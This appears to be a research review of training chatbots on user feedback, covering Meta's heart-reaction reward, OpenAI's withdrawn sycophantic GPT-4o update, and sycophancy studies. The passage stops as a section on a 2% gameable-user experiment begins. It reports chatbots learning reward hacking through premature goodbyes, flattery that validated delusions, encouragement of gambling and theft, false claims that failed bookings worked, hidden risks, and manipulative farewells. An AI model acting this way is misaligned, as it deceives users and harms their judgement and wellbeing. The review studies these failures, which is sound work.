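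If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the two sets of probabilities hardly differ, so the model hardly changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this when a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. They also connect the method to the user's hidden reward, but only by assuming that she is noisily rational in choosing her messages and that the model updates on them as an ideal statistician would.

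The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The researchers compared each model with its version before this training. For Qwen3-4B, they also tested training it to imitate the logged answers, which halved its AlpacaEval score. They did not compare self-distillation with RLHF or RLHI. Language models judged the answers on the open-ended benchmarks.

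The method can also adapt to one person. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted. But the same language model played the user and judged the answers, with instructions to ignore factual correctness. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method learns stated preferences, regardless of whether they are good for the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback, so someone who rewards misleading answers could get more of them. A user who is easily manipulated might reward such answers unintentionally.

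### How good the signal is

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about follow-ups. They found that training a model towards answers that drew positive reactions and away from those that drew negative ones can make it worse. Part of the problem is that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In both WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Many LMSYS users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and they praised it to encourage it to continue.

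Complaints were more useful for training, but not consistently. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two replacements for each answer that users had complained about, one using the complaint and one using only the request. A reward model preferred the replacement based on the complaint 48% of the time when its input included the complaint and 19% when it did not. Training on the content of complaints improved results on a benchmark of short questions written by researchers, but not on one with longer, more complex requests. Complaints were also hard to detect. In fully annotated conversations, a language model found 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

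Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that mistakes by the judges partly explain the result. In a second version of their repair experiment, they planted errors in good answers, so they knew what needed fixing. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. A language model judge preferred the corrected answer in 81% of these cases for the small model but only 55% for the large one. One reason may be that models miss the same errors when judging as when revising. When the large model acted as judge, it was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix without feedback and 72% of the time about those it could fix only with feedback.

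If this is right, benchmarks scored by language models may understate how much RLHI and self-distillation gain from users. This does not answer the objection about praise, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only complaints and requests for clarification. They also measured whether feedback improves a single answer, which is easier than improving a model for everyone.

### Satisfied users who do nothing

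Many users write no follow-up message, though they may copy or share an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct two problems with records of these actions. First, a user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or simply read it, so the log contains no definite negative examples. Second, people react to some kinds of good answers more than others. They often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it.

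The chance that a user copies an answer is the chance that she likes it multiplied by the chance that she copies an answer of that kind when she likes it. Suppose 70% of users like a factual answer and 70% like a chat reply, but users who like them copy the factual answer 90% of the time and the chat reply 10% of the time. Overall, 63% of users will copy the factual answer and 7% will copy the chat reply. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would rate the factual answer nine times as high.

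The correction, ImplicitRM, counts each uncopied answer as partly liked, with weight

P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This weight is 0.19 for the factual answer and 0.68 for the chat reply. If training counts each copied answer as fully liked and each uncopied one as partly liked, according to its weight, the total is again 70% for both. In practice, p and t are unknown, so two small neural networks estimate them. The formula turns the estimates into weights, the networks train on those weights, and the cycle repeats.

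Wang and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased if the weights are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log records only how often people copy an answer, which is the product of p and t. As with the cake-eater, the same behavior can have different explanations. A 7% rate could mean that 70% of people like the answer and 10% of those people copy it, or that 10% like it and 70% of those people copy it.

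ImplicitRM recovered people's preferences better than the other methods tested on three datasets with known ratings, where the researchers hid some of the positive ratings to imitate users who do not react. The reward model explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings with the naive approach, 28%, 48% and 75% with the best existing method for each dataset, and 31%, 52% and 79% with ImplicitRM. The tests did not include real copying or sharing. The correction estimates t from the request and the answer, not from the person, so the tastes of people who react far more often than others still count for more.

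### Deciding what to keep

A complaint can be clear and still be a poor general lesson. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up message into parts and compare them with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer must satisfy it, a "Spec" if it chooses among correct answers, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction. If a user asked for 100 words about vaccines and got more, "no, shorter please" is a Fix. If she set no limit, it is a Spec. If she also asks for a poem about her cat, that part is Null.

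The SLIFT system uses Fixes to change the model's default behaviour by self-distillation. A separate add-on to the model uses Specs to learn whether an answer needs an optional refinement. On a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary self-distillation reached 49.6.

The gains from real users' feedback were smaller. For Ministral3-14B, another open model, SLIFT raised the win rate against the logged answers by about one point, according to a reward model, and the IFEval score by 3.8 points. Li and colleagues partly attribute the small gain in win rate to the feedback itself. Using a language model to assess the feedback, they found relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but in only 50% of the real ones. The difference remained when they matched the kinds of task. This is a reason to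 give less weight to results from simulated users, including the fast personalisation in the self-distillation study.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) filters feedback by how far it differs from what the model predicts. The paper's system, UNO, has the model predict what users will want from an answer, then compares the prediction with what they asked for. If the two are close, UNO trains the model to answer differently. If they are far apart, it trains a separate critic that suggests revisions, because unexpected feedback may be either valuable or noise, and the model cannot distinguish the two. This protects the model from unusual feedback but not from a bias it shares with its users. For example, if both are biased towards unnecessary citations, the model will predict requests for them, and UNO will train it on those requests.

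### Learning on the job

Mistakes in choosing feedback can accumulate when a model keeps training on its own work. *Learning through Discernment* studied very small models that trained every night on attempts that a judge had accepted, mostly in a simulated online shop. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself with the help of users' comments, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and averaged 5 after a year.

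A separate model that interpreted users' reactions did not reliably prevent this. One version treated polite thanks as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three failed attempts that users had thanked it for on the first night, and its score dropped to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. A later version waited for a clear verdict from the user, and scores in four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks. By day 60, scores in those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts used for training were successes. The cause is unknown, but clear verdicts were rare and provided only about two training examples a day.

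Users' reactions could also be misleading even when read correctly. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking, and they often thanked it sincerely when it had not. Failures made up 80% of the conversations it learned from, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Learning only from true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because most of those examples came from airline bookings. All the users were simulated, and the shopping models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so results might differ for larger models with real users.

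Programmers are better able to check what they get. In *Echo* (2026), Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent describe training the code-completion model in the company's CodeBuddy assistant on its users' edits. When the assistant suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text on either side and waits until the developer has finished editing there. It then treats whatever lies between those two pieces of text as the suggestion the model should have made. A language model trims this to a length that a person can check in seconds, and further filters remove faulty code and passwords.

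Over five months, as the team improved this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These rates reflect real users' decisions, but acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. The training also taught the model when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. The AI-written share of the Tencent developers' code rose by only 3.1 points. Dong and colleagues also note that a developer's final code may be a quick workaround, which the training would treat as the right answer.

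## Meta AI's training on heart reactions

A heart on a chatbot's message shows only that something about it pleased the user, whereas a programmer's edit to suggested code shows what the programmer wanted instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot to earn more hearts, and what else changed when they did.

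Han and colleagues argue that because RLHF annotators compare answers using guidelines that researchers wrote, a model trained on their choices learns the standards in those guidelines. These may miss users' own goals, circumstances and values, so they conclude that developers who aim to serve users should learn from them directly. In Coyne's terms, the annotators extend the designers' judgement, while hearts are evidence of something the designers do not know. Han and colleagues claim only that hearts are a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a measure of satisfaction itself.

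### Why hearts

A user leaves a heart by holding a finger on a message and picking the emoji. Nobody asks for the reaction, so it counts as implicit feedback, although its meaning is clearer than that of silence or a copied answer. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as the measure of long-term satisfaction, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after her first day. They compared retention with first-day reactions, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the user had written and how often she had asked for images.

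Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These associations are modest. If half of new users stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 52% staying. They also don't show that lovable answers make users stay, because a user who already likes the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

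### Predicting a rare reaction

About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. To prevent this, the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the probability of a heart, called P[Love], from the text, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty as RLHF reward models.

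The training data contains so many extra hearts that the predicted probabilities are much too high. In testing, the ordinary chatbot's answers scored 0.022 on average, while real users gave hearts to about 0.001 of its messages. This does little harm, since training depends only on which answers score higher than others.

A more serious difficulty is that each heart rates a single answer, whereas RLHF raters compare two answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired comparisons and kept one answer from each pair, labelled 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, every 0 in that dataset marked an answer that a rater had rejected, while a 0 in the heart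 data usually means that the user did nothing, which Wang and colleagues stress is not the same as disliking the answer.

Given one message with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising affectionate conversations rather than good answers, because hearts are concentrated in a few uses, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shortcut in reward models that Meta trained on user reactions to its AI characters. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could do well by identifying the type.

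P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for appropriate refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. The researchers left this bias in place and used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

### Three rewards and a live test

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot, Llama 3 70B, with a variant of a method for pursuing several conflicting goals at once from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024). One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both using annotators' comparisons, and P[Love] was the third. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training made that answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights on helpfulness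 and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the chatbot.

Each reward model had its own set of prompts. During training on the heart prompts, P[Love] alone determined the winning reply, and the helpfulness model was not used to assess whether that reply made sense.

The researchers then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning each user to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The hearts in the table come from this live test, and the helpfulness and safety results come from fixed sets of prompts.

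| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but many prompts came from the same users, some of whom leave far more hearts than others. If the calculation accounted for this, the 28% gain would very likely still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

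The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages are a poor way to express them because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter. With a gap of 0.07, the original version's answer would win about 52% of comparisons, and with a gap of 0.25, it would win about 56%. So the version with the most hearts was noticeably but not drastically less helpful, at least according to a reward model.

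Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions, while wrongful refusals fell slightly. This would fit a chatbot that had become a little less willing to refuse requests. The paper's introduction mentions a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but that description is too favorable to the version that achieved the gain. Han and colleagues themselves prefer the smaller weight.

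### Bye! Sending love!

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When a user said thank you, the original chatbot might wish her a wonderful rest of the day, while the heart-trained one wished her a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity".

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too early. In one example, a user says hello and it replies that it was nice chatting with her. In another, someone types gibberish several times and the version with the larger weight says goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Because users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user had finished. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average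 message to have a heart.

Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report it only for the version with the larger weight, because only that version was conspicuously repetitive. But the version with the smaller weight wrote "bye" almost three times as often as the original, so it seems to have learned a milder form of the same behavior.

The goodbyes can't account for much of the increase in hearts. If the extra goodbyes were twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, the rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. The other 26 points must have come from something else, and the warmer tone is the obvious candidate.

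As one remedy, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye could then still be rewarded after "thanks, that's all" but not after "hello".

Rewarding hearts produces a chatbot that tries to end conversations quickly, but rewarding time spent in the app can push it in the opposite direction. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined popular companion apps' responses to 1,200 farewells and found manipulative tactics, such as guilt or teasing hints, in 37% of cases. In their experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They don't show how the companies trained these apps, but a developer who rewarded time spent in the app would be rewarding replies like these.

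Meta's team for AI characters later decided against training directly on predicted reactions. Nie and colleagues tested hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found that users often skip the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which teaches a model to be wordy instead of asking. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, whom Han and colleagues had hoped to do without, although these annotators judged which answer was more engaging.

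### Whose hearts count

Han and colleagues also broke down the live results by type of conversation. Among the ten most common types, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These are close to the emotional conversations in which people were already leaving hearts. Someone who asks for a train time and closes the app after getting it usually leaves no heart, so she adds only another 0 to the training data, although she gets the bubblier chatbot too.

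Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all hearts come from 5% of conversations. If 1,000 conversations received 100 hearts, 50 conversations would average one heart each, and the other 950 would average about 0.053. Each conversation in the smaller group would then count, on average, about 19 times as much as one in the larger group when the reward model learns what people love. Adding more messages with hearts to the training set would not change this ratio, because it would multiply the hearts from both groups equally.

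The paper does not report how concentrated the hearts were, so the true ratio could be smaller or much larger. Developers could weight each topic by its share of conversations, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) do with thumbs ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. The result would still depend on the few people in each topic who react.

The paper also does not give the ages of the people who left hearts. Children use Meta AI, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported that Meta had introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with it. If children's reactions were in the training data, some of the hearts were immature signals, and a reward model that receives only the conversation and the heart cannot treat them differently from adults' hearts.

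### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

The paper's strongest result is how well its reward model, P[Love], predicted heart reactions. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, and had P[Love] score their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that the company had observed in live tests. Even with only ten versions, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Because every version answered the same prompts, P[Love] could not have achieved this just by recognising affectionate conversations.

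Before any user sees a version, Meta can therefore use P[Love] to check whether it would earn fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since P[Love] mainly captures positive tone.

The correlation is less reassuring for versions trained to raise P[Love], because training favors answers that the reward model overrates. Average scores rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both shortfalls are within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions had become less accurate.

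*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that using a language model to predict long-term outcomes requires assuming both that its scores track people's immediate reactions and that those reactions track the outcome. The 0.95 supports only the first assumption. Han and colleagues' evidence for the second is the modest association between hearts and retention, and they report no retention figures for the heart-trained versions. They suspect that the premature goodbyes please users in the short term but reduce later engagement.

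Even an increase in retention would not show that users were better off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives, and the chatbot either took their side or did not. Those it sided with were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Rewarding hearts or retention could therefore favour a chatbot that takes the user's side.

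Cheerfulness alone may be harmless. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like style did not significantly affect people's judgement of the conflict or their willingness to make amends, but taking their side did. Han and colleagues measured how positive the chatbot sounded but not how often it endorsed what users had done, so we can't tell from their results whether it became more sycophantic or only more effusive. Asking users again after they had acted on its advice would help distinguish the two. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tried this with eight people over two weeks, and their later ratings differed from their initial ones.

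## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode.

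### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

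Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts out equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer, and that the candid answer's total reward is 0.7 higher. By Lambert's formula with β = 0.1, training makes the model give the candid answer 99.9% of the time. If three changes each reduce the candid answer's lead by 0.3, any one alone leaves the model giving it 98% of the time. All three together put the candid answer 0.2 behind, and the model gives it 12% of the time.

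OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. Meta's test of hearts is better evidence about cause, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight placed on hearts. Memory had made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as OpenAI knew, not in general. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

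### Why the tests did not stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, tested its safety, had experts chat with it, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules discouraged it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

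The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same signal. It tracked thumbs ratings, choices between answers and how much people used ChatGPT. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would do well on all three measures. Averages could also hide harm to a small group of easily swayed users.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

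Employees told the New York Times about a clearer warning, in a report that appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too prone to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the report, wrote that managers prioritised engagement and approved the release despite the team's concerns.

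The accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem, but in all of them users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated its users' ratings as an authority on whether to launch, when they were only evidence of what those users liked.

### What the complaints caught

VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints from users that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback that weekend and acted within three days of the start of the release. The complaints revealed a fault that the company's tests had missed, which is a good argument for continuing to listen to users.

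Complaints probably revealed the problem when ratings had not because a thumbs-up rates only one answer, and a user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may have no reason to doubt it. When millions of people use the same chatbot, they can compare its answers and notice that it calls everyone's plan brilliant. A few well-documented complaints can also alert a company even if most users are content.

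However, this alarm depends on people noticing a fault and objecting to it. A sudden change is easier to notice than a tendency that was always there. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of the behaviour. About 9.5% of them expressed serious concern, for example that ChatGPT might validate harmful thoughts, and about 1.3% reported a loss of trust. Other users valued ChatGPT's agreement as emotional support.

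### Sycophancy in models nobody withdrew

Cheng and colleagues measured that tendency by calculating how often a chatbot endorses what a user has done or plans to do. They counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, because their automatic judge could not reliably classify vaguer ones. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the chatbots sided with them in 51% of cases. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that caused the outcry.

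Researchers had linked this tendency to human feedback before the incident. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models changed their answers when users disagreed. The researchers also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views, so training on those preferences could teach a model to agree with users.

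Later experiments tested how agreement affects the people who receive it. Besides their live-chat study with 800 people, Cheng and colleagues had 1,605 people imagine being the person in a dispute whom most readers thought was in the wrong. Those who read a reply taking their side rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right than those who read a critical reply, and they were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

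Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. A user who mistakes agreement for impartial advice will give the reply a thumbs-up in good faith.

These experiments probably overstate how much people like agreement for its own sake. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from a dislike of being condemned. They did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

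*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. But the ordinary chatbot, already fairly sycophantic, also had higher averages than both of the deliberately sycophantic versions. This suggests that users rate a chatbot lower for being candid but don't keep rating it higher as it flatters them more, which would fit both the good A/B results and the later backlash. The study also found no significant difference between the versions in how much people's confidence in their opinions changed, so the effects on judgement in personal conflicts may not extend to every topic.

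Warning users about sycophancy does not seem to be enough to prevent its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about real conflicts. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Labels might therefore make users' ratings more critical while leaving their judgement just as distorted.

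### Three weeks of agreement

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people came to regret the agreement they had enjoyed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person a chatbot that agreed with the user, a neutral one, one that challenged the user, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

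After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than the other groups did, and they found the chatbot more helpful. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The gap between their willingness to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was also 0.37 points smaller. Both effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how much time people spent with others or how open they were to being wrong.

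In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

These results make long-term satisfaction a doubtful remedy. If a developer had measured users' satisfaction after three weeks, the sycophantic chatbot would still have scored higher. To detect the harm, the developer would have to ask users about their lives outside the chat, such as whether they had made up with a friend. Such answers arrive late and depend on much besides the chatbot, so they are harder to use as a reward than a thumbs-up.

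### What OpenAI changed

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- train the model away from sycophancy and test for it before releases;
- treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
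- give users more control over the chatbot's personality and look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback.

The clearest progress is in training and testing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The A/B tests are stronger evidence because they used a random sample of answers to real users. But if OpenAI used similar scoring in training and in these tests, some of the improvement could be reward hacking, with the model learning to avoid what the scoring detects.

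Some users complained that GPT-5's new tone was too formal, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. OpenAI's announcement, which a user quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had neither run nor disclosed this kind of test for the April update.

OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o, which it had removed when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder reported that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day by then, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions about its removal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want.

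OpenAI's later tests cover some of the slower effects of agreeable chatbots. In October 2025 the company introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant it added tests that simulate long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results than the previous model on emotional reliance among users under 18.

It is harder to verify whether OpenAI now lets concerns about personality block a launch. The Astra card describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking abilities. A company has little reason to announce that it held back an update for being too agreeable, so outsiders may learn only about the overly agreeable updates that it released.

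## An experiment in which 2% of users could be swayed

OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered so many people that their complaints exposed the problem within days. A chatbot that flattered only the people who welcomed it would probably draw fewer complaints. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such a chatbot. The experiment used small models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, and only simulated users, so it can show what this kind of training may lead to, but not how often it does so in practice.

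The researchers call a user gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from her by harmful means. An example is a woman who wants permission to keep gambling and gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that grants it.

### Training on simulated thumbs

In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a new batch of opening prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. A second language model, told what kind of user to play, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO can learn from ratings of single answers. The updated chatbot was used in the next round, and training continued until ratings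 stopped rising.

The prompts, 128,000 in all, covered four settings.

| Setting | Prompts | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 12,800 | Not hearing about errors | To claim that failed bookings had worked, or to discourage booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | A risky choice that turned out pleasantly | To leave out the risks, so that more users took them |
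| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement with their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every user was gameable. Llama had been through safety training and initially behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted approval for selling her employer's medication to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot praised the plan. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

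In the booking setting, unlike the others, a user does not need any particular weakness to be misled. The booking tool always failed, and the user could not see this. Anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking they believe it has made, as the simulated customers in *Learning through Discernment* did.

### Two users in a hundred

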